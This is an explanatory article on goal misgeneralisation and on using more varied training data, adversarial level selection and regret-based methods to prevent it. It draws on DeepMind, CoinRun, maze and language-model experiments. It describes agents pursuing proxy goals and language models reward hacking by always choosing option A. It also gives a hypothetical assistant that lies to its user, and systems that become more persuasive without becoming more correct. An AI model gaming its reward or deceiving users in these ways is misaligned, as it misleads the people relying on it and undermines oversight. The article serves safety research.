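# Using More Diverse Training Data to Prevent Goal Misgeneralisation

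## What is goal misgeneralisation, and why might more varied training data prevent it?

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a machine-learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. This happens even though the training feedback was correct and training seemed to go well. AI safety researchers study the problem because a capable system with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that stops working. One proposed remedy is to train the system on more varied situations, so that pursuing the wrong goal earns less reward during training.

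*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), gives a well-known example. An agent moves through a simulated landscape full of obstacles and has to visit several coloured spheres in a particular order. The order changes at random each episode, and the agent does not know it at the start. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions and the training process strengthens those that earn reward. It gains reward for entering the correct next sphere and loses reward for entering a wrong one. In training, the agent often has a partner that visits the spheres in the right order and drops out at a random point. The agent learns to follow this partner and to remember the route once it is alone.

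Then the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, avoiding the obstacles competently but losing reward at sphere after sphere, and scored far worse than a player moving at random. Its input included its own past rewards, so it had the information to do better. Ideally, it would have followed the partner until the first penalty and then chosen its own route. It had never been rewarded for following itself, only for visiting the spheres in the right order. But the partner in training always used the right order, so whenever the partner was present, following it meant doing the same.

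In this example, the *intended goal* is to visit the spheres in the right order, which is what the designers want and what the feedback rewards. Following the partner is a *proxy goal*, which leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. The change from good partners to a bad one is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system is trained in and those it is used in.

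Shah and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralisation if, in a new situation, the system still has the capabilities needed for the intended goal but its behaviour fits a different goal instead. They acknowledge that "capability" is hard to define, and provisionally call a system capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Saying that a system has a "goal" means only that its behaviour can be described as doing some task well, regardless of what happens inside the system.

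Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) offer a more formal test in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It compares two probabilities for the path τ that an agent follows in the new environment. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that path if it came from an agent optimising some reward function, averaged over possible reward functions. The second, p_dev(τ), is its probability if it came from a device, a fixed rule of action that need not optimise anything, averaged over possible rules. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent could still have achieved the intended goal.

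The condition matters because some failures involve no goal at all. When the DeepMind researchers turned the sphere agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This is a *capability failure*. It is also the milder outcome, because an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this environment, while one that follows a bad partner scores well below zero.

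Faulty rewards are a separate problem, which researchers call specification gaming or goal misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems trained on feedback became more persuasive to the people judging their answers without being right more often. The feedback in that experiment rewarded the wrong thing, whereas the sphere agent's feedback was always correct but covered too few cases.

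Whether more data can help depends on this difference, because new situations with the same faulty feedback would only reinforce the fault. The two failures can be hard to tell apart. InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI tuned on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps the raters had seen few harmful requests, so the proxy goal "give an informative answer" fitted nearly everything they rated. But they were also told to put helpfulness first, and may have approved of such answers. Shah and colleagues asked one of the model's developers, who guessed that the ratings on such answers were noisy. They did not settle which failure it was.

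### Why training can settle on the wrong goal

Training selects a system by its score on the training situations. If two candidates score equally well there and differ only elsewhere, the score does not determine which one training produces. Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to *inductive bias*, the tendency of a given network and training method to arrive at some solutions more readily than others, and to chance, such as the random numbers from which a neural network starts.

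Inductive bias may well favour the proxy goal. Langosco and colleagues expect proxy goals to be easier to learn than intended ones, because they can rest on simpler features or bring reward more often along the way. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

Experiments in small mazes support both influences. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape, most of them in two stages with a target for each stage. They then offered the agents pairs of objects to choose between. For about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a simple ranking of objects for each agent correctly predicted which of the two it would reach more often. Shape generally affected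 the agents' choices more than colour did, and preferences from the first stage persisted through a second stage that did not reward them.

For chance, the evidence comes from Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and changed nothing between runs except the random seed, which fixes the network's starting weights and the particular training mazes. Faced afterwards with a green line and a yellow gem, many agents went for the line and others for the gem, mostly with their skills intact. The likely reason is almost comically arbitrary. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, and an agent that happened to detect its target through the green channel would head for the green line, which looks like a preference for shape but isn't one. (The channel accounts for a good part of the variation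 between agents, though not all of it.)

Results from toy mazes are not a reliable guide to which goal a large system will favour. But in the seed experiment, the designers repeated the same training 100 times and got agents with different goals, which suggests that a good reward and a good training score don't guarantee that an agent has learned the intended goal.

### A worked example: booking flights

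Shah and colleagues also give a case small enough to work by hand. An assistant has to learn how a user, Alice, chooses flights. It assumes that she scores every flight as

score = (w₁ × cost) + (w₂ × stops) + (w₃ × night),

where "night" is 1 if any part of the journey is at night and 0 otherwise, and that she takes the flight with the highest score. The assistant then searches for weights that reproduce her past choices. Her true weights are [−1, −5, −3]: she dislikes paying, dislikes night flights, and dislikes stops most of all.

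The assistant has seen two of Alice's past choices. In the first, she chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. In the second, she chose a non-stop night flight costing 8 over a one-stop night flight at 5 and a one-stop day flight at 7. Her true weights reproduce both choices, but so do the weights [1, −5, 2], which describe someone who *likes* expensive flights and night flights.

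Each time, Alice took the only non-stop flight on offer. A strong enough dislike of stops explains all her choices, whether the weights on price and night are positive or negative. When the paper's assistant learns the wrong weights and is given a new list of flights, it books the one Alice would have liked least.

Repeating the same two choices a thousand times would not rule out either set of weights. The assistant's training lacks a *distinguishing situation*, one in which pursuing the proxy goal scores worse than pursuing the intended goal. The paper's example includes only these two training choices, and the ones added below are not from the paper.

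Suppose Alice also chooses between two non-stop day flights that differ only in price, one costing 3 and the other 7. The flights score −3 and −7 under her true weights, so she takes the cheaper one. They score 3 and 7 under the weights [1, −5, 2], which would have led her to take the expensive one, so her choice rules those weights out.

A problem remains, because the weights [−1, −5, 2] handle price correctly but still favour night flights. They reproduce both original choices and the new one, and fail only when Alice chooses between a day and a night flight at the same price. The table gives the scores, with the flight Alice took listed first in each row.

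| Choice | Flights on offer | Alice's weights [−1, −5, −3] | [1, −5, 2] | [−1, −5, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1 | 7, non-stop, night; 4, one stop, night; 8, one stop, day | −10, −12, −13 | 9, 1, 3 | −5, −7, −13 |
| Original 2 | 8, non-stop, night; 5, one stop, night; 7, one stop, day | −11, −13, −12 | 10, 2, 2 | −6, −8, −12 |
| Added: price | 3, non-stop, day; 7, non-stop, day | −3, −7 | 3, 7 (wrong) | −3, −7 |
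| Added: night | 5, non-stop, day; 5, non-stop, night | −5, −8 | 5, 7 (wrong) | −5, −3 (wrong) |

Each correlation that training leaves untested needs its own example to break it, so one example that varies price and hour together is not enough. If Alice chooses between a non-stop day flight at 3 and a non-stop night flight at 7, she takes the day flight, and [1, −5, 2] fails as before. But [−1, −5, 2] scores the flights −3 and −5, so it also picks the day flight, which is cheaper.

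Even the four choices in the table determine only the direction of Alice's preferences, not their strength. The weights [−1, −5, −1] are consistent with all four choices, but an agent using them would book her on a non-stop night flight priced at 5 when she would gladly have paid 7 to fly by day.

### More varied data as a remedy

With three weights, a designer can list what the training choices have left open. The remedy in the 2022 paper applies the same reasoning to systems for which no such list exists. Goal misgeneralisation can occur when a system in use meets a situation that was absent from training and in which the intended goal and the proxy would lead to different behaviour, so Shah and colleagues call including more situations in training a natural approach. The sphere agent's developers had suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn to copy selectively.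 Shah and colleagues tried the remedy in CoinRun, a simple platform game, and found that it worked.

More variety does not necessarily prevent goal misgeneralisation, though, and some variety is needed for the problem to arise. Langosco and colleagues note that agents whose training is too uniform tend to memorise sequences of moves, which fail when the environment changes. This is a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralisation, because an agent can only pursue the wrong goal competently in a new environment if its training was varied enough to give it robust skills. A designer could therefore add a lot of variety and get a more capable agent that still pursues the proxy goal.

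Shah and colleagues warn that designers would have to anticipate *all* the relevant kinds of diversity before deploying the system. People often fail at this even in image classification, a much simpler setting. One program for classifying skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it. The task looks even harder for features of the world that never varied in training, such as the absence of a pandemic. Shah and colleagues also suggest maintaining several candidate goals and deferring to humans where those goals conflict, understanding and improving inductive biases, inspecting the computation inside a model (interpretability), and having AI models help evaluate one another. They conclude that no combination of current techniques is a complete solution.

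Google DeepMind still proposes this remedy, which it now calls "robust training". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the company's technical plan for artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still recommend that paper as the best account of their team's overall approach. Robust training means training a system on a wider range of inputs, especially ones that cause failures. Developers might look for inputs the system is uncertain about, search automatically for inputs that make it misbehave, or keep training it after deployment.

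The 2025 plan acknowledges that an automated search may fix one easily found kind of failure and leave others. In discussing the AI "judges" that would supply much of the feedback, Shah and colleagues note that the data needed for a given level of generalisation can grow exponentially with the size of the input space. They therefore add a second line of defence, including monitoring and restricted access, to limit the harm if training still produces a misaligned system. They are also unsure how bad goal misgeneralisation could get. As of 2025, they had examples of it, but none in which it had produced an undesirable long-term goal.

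The same difficulty arises when a developer has to argue that a finished system is safe. One possible argument is that the system got the right incentives in training, so it should be pursuing the right goal. Shah and colleagues regard goal misgeneralisation as a significant challenge to any such argument, because it is unclear how a developer could show that training covered enough of the situations the system may meet in use.

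## Does varying the training levels fix the problem in game-playing agents?

Varying the levels can fix the problem if the right feature varies. Much of the evidence comes from CoinRun, a game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the right end. A program generates each level from scratch, so the agent can't rely on memorising a few routes and has to learn to spot the different kinds of object in the game, as Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues explain in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020).

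Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places within its reach. (They later revised the paper and retitled it *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.) The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran to the end of the level and collected the coin only when it happened to bump into it. Getting the coin and going to the far right had required the same moves in training, and the agent had learned to go to the far right.

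Even the proxy goal was hard to identify. The agent had two parts, an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, with no discernible difference when a coin was in view, which suggests a preference for reaching the end wall. However, "move right" describes the actor's behaviour better than "reach the end", because when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times that it got there, even though the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall.

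### How much variety was enough in CoinRun

Koch and colleagues then trained agents with the coin at a random position 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time, and tested them all on levels where its position was always random. The more often the coin was placed randomly in training, the less often an agent missed it and ran to the end. Most of the improvement came from the increase from 0% to 2%, which cut these failures by about two thirds.

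Two per cent of 100,000 levels is about 2,000, and not all of those are distinguishing situations, since an agent that just runs right will bump into many of the coins anyway. But when it misses a coin, it loses the whole reward for that level, which may be why so few levels had such a large effect. The change also had a small drawback. The agent died or got stuck in more episodes, perhaps because fetching a coin from an arbitrary place takes more skill than running right.

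The 2% figure is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that ordinary training on randomly drawn levels can still produce an agent that pursues the proxy goal if levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are too rare.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the CoinRun experiment, but instead varied how far the coin could be from the right-hand end of the level. They placed the coin at random within this distance, and allowed a greater distance for some agents than for others. They averaged their results over 10 random seeds and ran 1,000 test episodes for each trained agent. Agents that had only seen coins in the rightmost 20% of the level during training collected coins anywhere in it during testing.

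In DeepMind's *coinrun videos*, an agent trained with the coin fixed at the end of the level dodges the monsters, gets to the end and stays there until the episode times out with no reward. An agent trained with the coin in the rightmost 20% of the level dodges just as well and picks up the coin wherever it is.

Average scores can hide this difference because even the agent with the wrong goal collects some coins. Shah and colleagues tested whether the agent was looking for coins by making them invisible. Its reward hardly changed, which suggests it had been hitting coins by accident on its way to the end of the level. A score on levels where the coin has been moved therefore means little without an invisible-coin score to compare it with.

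Koch and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, whereas the DeepMind team varied its position in every level but kept it within the rightmost 20%. The DeepMind team chose positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, so their agent probably saw the coin in only three places, and in most of its levels the coin was short of the end. Neither experiment shows what would happen if the coin moved both rarely and only a little.

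### Why thousands of levels had not helped

The original training was already varied by most standards. Koch and colleagues used 100,000 levels, and the DeepMind team drew theirs from a pool of nearly 100 million. But the coin was always at the end of the level during training, and agents in both experiments ran past it when it was placed elsewhere.

Each new level had a different arrangement of platforms, gaps and enemies, which gave the agent more practice in getting through levels. But going right led to the coin in every level, so none of them could distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of going right. Only varying the coin's position could do that.

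Varied layouts still matter for skill, and agents can need many of them. OpenAI's *The generalization challenge* describes agents that trained on 20,000 randomly generated mazes and still did noticeably worse in mazes they had not seen. An agent like that may fail in a new maze before anyone can tell what goal it has.

Varied training is therefore both a precondition of goal misgeneralisation and a remedy for it. Koch and colleagues expect almost every real task to involve varied training, because a system can't become competent without it.

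### Mazes, keys and monsters

Results in other games are more mixed. In one maze experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around the corner, and made the region larger for each successive agent. This is close to what the DeepMind team did with the coin, but it worked less well. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

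One possible reason is that CoinRun shows only the stretch of the level around the agent, so fetching a coin near the end looks much like fetching one in the middle. An agent that sees a whole maze at once could learn to look for cheese only near the corner. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the games differ in other ways too. Still, the maze result suggests that a little variety around the usual position won't always be enough.

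Training can also fail to vary features other than position. In another of the team's games, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in the corner of the screen.

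These mazes were all different too, but the ratio of keys to chests stayed the same, and a fixed ratio is easier to overlook than a coin that never moves. Koch and colleagues did not report training an agent on mixed ratios, so their experiment shows how this failure arises but not whether more variety would fix it.

In a DeepMind game called Monster Gridworld, the training episodes lacked variety in length. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The best strategy is to focus on shields while monsters remain, then on apples.

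Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on episodes of 200. They trained 10 agents for each length, dropped the best and the worst, and ran each of the remaining eight for 100 episodes. Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, so "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" lead to nearly the same behaviour. The agents trained on 25 steps often destroyed all the monsters during the longer test, then kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples.

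The agents' goal was partly right, somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when needed. Training also gave them the information they needed, since it rewarded them for apples and never for picking up a shield. But an agent that overvalued shields could still score well in 25 steps, so training did little to correct it.

Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random. The 100-step episodes were only half as long as the test, but they included the monster-free stage. More 25-step episodes with new starting layouts would have added little, because an agent reaches that stage mainly by surviving long enough and destroying the monsters itself.

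### Adding variety late

A developer may not discover that the training levels lacked variety until an agent has learned the wrong goal. Another DeepMind game, Tree Gridworld, gives some evidence on whether new experience can still correct that goal. The agent gets a point for each tree it chops down. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best policy is to leave some alone. The agent learns continuously in a world that never resets.

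At first the agent is so bad at chopping that chopping faster always increases its reward, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" both fit its experience. Then it gets good enough to clear nearly all the trees, and its reward stays close to zero for a long time. Eventually it learns to spare trees when few are left, and both the forest and its reward recover. The new situation corrected the agent's goal, but the agent had to cause the damage before it could learn from it. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently.

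Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct a CoinRun agent without giving it any rewards in the new levels. They first trained it in the usual way, with the coin at the end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in other places and recorded what it saw in the first 50 time-steps of each. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

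A person could then look at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate reward function and pick the right one. This choice was the only human feedback. The agent trained on the chosen function for another 100,000 time-steps, in addition to the 200 million used for the standard agent. The researchers also tried a "prudent" version that skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two candidates. They tested each agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

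| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed routine of moving and jumping right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent, trained with the coin at the end | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the reward | 71.70% |

The standard agent barely beat a routine that ignored its surroundings, and the researchers attributed the difference to the agent's skill at avoiding hazards. ACE did better, and in one level it turned back for a coin that the standard agent had left behind. But ACE still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, so the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates the result.

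ACE still needs varied levels, with the coin and the end of the level apart in some of them, but no one has to specify which events in those levels deserve a reward. That could help where new situations are easy to collect but hard to score. Armstrong and colleagues did not compare ACE with simply rewarding the agent for collecting coins in varied places. ACE is also proprietary, which makes the result harder to check.

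In Brown and Young's maze experiments, early preferences persisted through later training, which suggests that late corrections may be incomplete. One agent learned to reach a blue diamond and then, in a second stage, a red cross. It came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. Early training could also interfere with learning new goals. When both targets were red, for example, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for red, and the agent learned to value the new shape much less than it otherwise would have.

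For a CoinRun agent that has already learned to run right, this suggests that some of the old preference might survive later training with the coin in varied places. But the experiment did not test that. In the runs behind these findings, the second-stage mazes contained only the new target, so the agent never had to choose between the two targets and keeping its old preference did not reduce its reward. In a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle, an agent that runs past the coin does lose its reward.

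The effect of training order may also be modest. Brown and Young built a model to predict the agents' preferences from their training, and a version that ignored the order of the stages was almost as accurate as the full model. They used a single network design and trained each agent with one random seed. A more direct test would train two groups of agents on the same number of moved-coin levels, spread throughout training for one group and placed at the end for the other, and compare how often each group ran past the coin.

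## What if designers do not know which situations to include?

In the CoinRun experiments, the researchers already knew that the coin's position mattered, so they varied it. Designers who don't know which feature matters can use *domain randomisation*, which means varying many features at random in the hope of including the right one. They list the features that their simulator can change, such as the size of the world or the number of obstacles, and set a range for each. The training program picks a random value for each feature from its range, builds a situation with those values, lets the agent act in it, and updates the agent according to the reward it earned. The program then repeats the process with new values.

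*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022) traces the technique to robotics, where simulated training is cheap but never quite matches reality. In 2017, Tobin and colleagues, among others, randomised their simulations so that what a system learned in them would carry over to real robots. In 2019, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI made the ranges of randomisation adjust automatically to the system's performance. Their controller, trained in simulation, could manipulate a Rubik's cube with a real robot hand.

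### A randomised partner that was never wrong

DeepMind used this automatic version to train the sphere-visiting agent. The program varied seven features: the size of the world, two kinds of obstacle, two aspects of the terrain's bumpiness, the partner's speed, and how often the partner appeared or disappeared. It measured progress by how much the agent gained from its partner:

gain = ½ × (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo)/E

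Here E is the partner's own score. The agent's score is A_full with the partner present throughout, A_half with the partner present for the first half of the episode, and A_solo with the partner absent. An agent that ignores its partner has a gain near 0. One that follows perfectly but forgets the route when the partner leaves has a gain of about 0.75, and one that also remembers the route has a gain of about 1. From time to time, the program set one feature to the edge of its range and measured the gain there. It widened the range a little if the gain was above 0.85 and narrowed it if the gain was below 0.75.

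Gradually widening the ranges worked well for building skill. An agent that trained on the full ranges from the start gained only half as much from its partner. But none of the seven features could make the partner wrong, so drawing randomly from those ranges could never have produced a misleading partner.

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the work, reports that the agent kept repeating a wrong route that a partner had shown it, even after the partner was gone. In the earlier preprint, a partner showed the correct order for half an episode and then switched to a wrong one, and the agent copied the wrong order.

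The agent coped much better with a clumsy partner. It could work out and remember the route even when up to 30% of the partner's movements were random, although it had never met such a partner in training. But a clumsy partner is still heading for the right spheres, so following it still usually means visiting them in the right order. Robustness to this kind of noise is therefore weak evidence of which goal the agent has learned.

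Randomisation may even have prolonged the agent's reliance on its partner. In a small, flat world of fixed size, an agent learned first to follow, then to remember the route, and finally to find the right order by trial and error, with or without a partner. When the program kept enlarging the world, the agent never reached the trial-and-error stage. The developers wanted this result because they were studying imitation and needed tasks in which it stayed useful. An agent that experimented to find the order itself might have coped better with a misleading partner.

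As a remedy, Bhoopchand and colleagues suggested training the agent with a wider range of partners, including some that make random errors and some with different objectives. They proposed this as a hypothesis in the 2022 preprint and still had not tested it in the 2023 article. Shah and colleagues did not retrain the agent with such partners either.

If too many training partners were misleading, an agent might also learn to ignore them all and avoid the spheres altogether. An agent that the developers trained with no partner learned to avoid the spheres in this way. An agent loses a point for each wrong sphere, and a random order of five spheres is correct only one time in twelve.

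### How rare is too rare?

Designers who include the right kind of situation also have to include enough of it. The proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues compares α, the share of distinguishing levels in training, with ε, how far the agent's average score can fall short of the best possible when training ends. Training is finite, so it usually stops at a good agent rather than a perfect one.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. On ordinary levels, an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly also gets the best possible score for the intended goal. On distinguishing levels, which make up a share α of the total, it can lose at most 1 per level. Its average shortfall is therefore at most α, so the agent counts as good enough if α ≤ ε.

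With α = 1%, for example, ignoring the intended goal lowers the agent's average training score by at most 0.01. If a shortfall of 0.01 is acceptable in training, the score is no reason to reject this agent. But if 90% of the levels it meets in use are distinguishing, and it loses more than 0.5 on each, its average shortfall there is more than 0.45.

The proof shows that training can end this way, but not how often it will. The frequency depends on the inductive bias of the network and training method, which the proof leaves out.

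### Training on high-regret situations

One way to deal with rare situations is to look for them. *Regret* is the gap between the best score achievable in a situation and the score the agent gets. If an agent always runs to the corner of a maze, its regret is zero when the cheese is in the corner and high when the cheese is elsewhere.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore propose training against an *adversary*, a program that selects levels on which the agent's regret is as high as possible. The agent trains on those levels, and the adversary selects again as the agent's behaviour changes. While the agent is pursuing the proxy goal, its regret is highest on distinguishing levels, so the adversary selects them far more often than they would turn up by chance, even if nobody knows in advance what the proxy goal is.

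In the ideal case, this guarantees a limit on the agent's regret in use. Suppose the adversary always finds the mixture of levels with the highest regret, and training brings the agent's regret on its worst mixture to within ε of the lowest achievable value. If the agent can see everything relevant about its level, that value is zero, because some policy plays every level perfectly. The agent's regret is then at most ε on its worst mixture, and so on every mixture of the same levels, including the one it meets in use. In the example above, an agent with a shortfall of 0.01 in training could lose more than 0.45 in use. Under the guarantee, with ε = 0.01, it could lose at most 0.01 in either.

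The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything. The sphere agent doesn't know the correct order at the start, so even an ideal agent would have some regret while finding it out. The worst mixture may then be one where high regret is unavoidable, and the agent could still make avoidable mistakes on other mixtures.

Selecting the levels with the lowest scores, instead of those with high regret, favours impossible levels. When the researchers tried this in a maze game, the cheese was walled off from the mouse in about 80% of the levels that the adversary collected, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels. The agents didn't even learn to solve ordinary mazes. Selecting for regret excludes impossible levels, because no agent could do better on them and so their regret is zero.

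Real adversaries only approximate the ideal. The researchers tested two existing methods:

- *Prioritised level replay* generates random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each and stores those with the highest regret for training. It can only store a distinguishing level if one happens to turn up.
- *ACCEL* does the same but also makes random edits to the stored levels, so that one useful level can lead to many similar ones.

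Both methods require the best achievable score on a level. In practice, they can use the highest score the agent has achieved there so far. For comparison, the researchers also ran both methods with the true value, calculated by an algorithm that solves the maze.

### Three tests in mazes

The three test games, based on games from Langosco and colleagues, each put a mouse in a 13-by-13 grid. The researchers trained agents with distinguishing levels making up 0%, between 0.001% and 10%, or 100% of the total. They then tested the agents on levels that were nearly all distinguishing. The table shows roughly what share of training levels had to be distinguishing before agents trained with domain randomisation pursued the intended goal.

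| Game | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or picked up more keys than they could use.

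Regret-based methods mostly still worked when distinguishing levels were rarer. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with the true best scores did well in all three games at every share above zero, including one level in 100,000.

The exception was Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated best scores did worse than domain randomisation. A distinguishing level in this game has only three chests, so an agent rarely gets a high score on it by luck. The highest score so far could therefore be well below the best achievable score, which made the estimate of the agent's regret too low. The adversary then chose too few of the levels that the agent most needed. The same faulty estimates affected prioritised level replay less, probably because it could not compound the error by editing wrongly chosen levels.

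These thresholds of 1% and 10% lie on either side of the 2% that removed most failures in CoinRun. The thresholds depend on details of the game and the training. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input included the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers included each position once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at low shares.

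Longer training can also help. When 0.1% of the training levels in Cheese on a Dish were distinguishing levels, agents trained by domain randomisation gradually stopped going for the dish as training continued beyond 200 million steps. This fits the theory, because longer training should reduce the shortfall ε. But when distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomisation did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

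In another test, the distinguishing levels placed the cheese only within a limited region around the corner. Domain randomisation did badly whatever the size of the region. The regret-based methods selected more of these levels, and in some cases their agents learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze. An adversary can therefore sometimes compensate when the distinguishing levels are rare and cover only a limited range of cheese positions.

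However, none of the methods was fully reliable. When the researchers tested individual agents by moving the cheese square by square through a single maze, they found positions where an agent failed although it did well elsewhere.

### Situations the simulator cannot produce

An adversary can only select situations that the simulator can produce. This limit is clearest when α = 0, meaning that the original training levels include no distinguishing levels. In the main version of Cheese in the Corner, ACCEL's edits could change the walls and the mouse's starting place but not the position of the cheese. ACCEL therefore could not create distinguishing levels from the original ones, and the agents learned the wrong goal.

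The researchers then added an edit that moved the cheese to a random square. ACCEL now filled its store with distinguishing levels, and its agents learned to go to the cheese even at α = 0. The researchers had to give the program a way to move the cheese, but they didn't have to tell it that the cheese's position mattered.

The same limit would have applied to the sphere agent. An adversary choosing among its seven features could have changed the partner's speed but not its route. If the simulator had also allowed arbitrary routes, a search for high regret would probably have found misleading partners quickly, because the agent lost so many points with them.

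The reward also has to be right in the new situations. This is easy to arrange in a maze, where a program can award a point for reaching the cheese wherever it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases. An adversary could then keep selecting the situations where the reward is faulty, because a well-behaved agent would appear to have high regret there. Training on those situations would teach the agent to pursue the faulty reward.

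The researchers expect more capable AI systems to make better adversaries, which could find or construct rare situations more effectively. Designers would still need a trustworthy reward for those situations.

Many features that matter in real use are hard to simulate or don't occur to anyone. Shah and colleagues call a feature of the world *fixed* if it never varied during training. They imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's social life. Alice usually met her friends in restaurants, so the goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange the meeting where Alice would like it" led to the same bookings.

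Then the pandemic begins and Alice asks for a video call. An assistant with the intended goal sets up the call, but an assistant with the proxy goal tries to persuade her to go to a restaurant. When she says she would rather not get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. It may do this even if it can correctly predict what she prefers.

A simulator could include pandemics, but its designers would have to think of adding them, and the reward would have to reflect what Alice would want during a pandemic. Shah and colleagues list other fixed features, such as the absence of a major world war and the availability of cheap, clean water in developed countries. They also worry about a chain reaction in a world with many powerful AI systems. A change in one fixed feature might cause a few systems to fail, and those failures could push the world further from the conditions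 the other systems were trained on. Nobody knows how many fixed features would cause goal misgeneralisation if they changed, and Shah and colleagues call for experiments to estimate the proportion.

Designers can miss relevant variety even when it is less unusual than a pandemic. Shah and colleagues discuss an image classifier, which Zech and colleagues studied in 2018, that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. It was more likely to report pneumonia if the image came from a hospital whose patients were in worse health, so it had partly learned to recognise the hospital. The images came from more than one hospital, but the hospital was correlated with the disease. To break that correlation, the designers would have needed more images of pneumonia from the hospitals with healthier patients, and more images without it from the others.

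## Does broader training data help language models?

Broader training data has helped in several experiments on language models, but the quality of the answers in that data mattered at least as much as the range of situations it covered.

The closest parallel to CoinRun's fixed coin is an experiment in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026). The researchers turned 1,266 school maths problems into four-option questions and always put the correct answer at option A. They then used reinforcement learning to train models from three openly available families, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. The rewards for correct answers were accurate, but a model that always chose A would receive the same reward as one that solved every problem. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with the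 correct answer in varying positions.

All the models answered 135 new questions with the answer positions shuffled. After the always-A training, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% of the answers right, roughly the same as guessing. After the shuffled training, it chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right.

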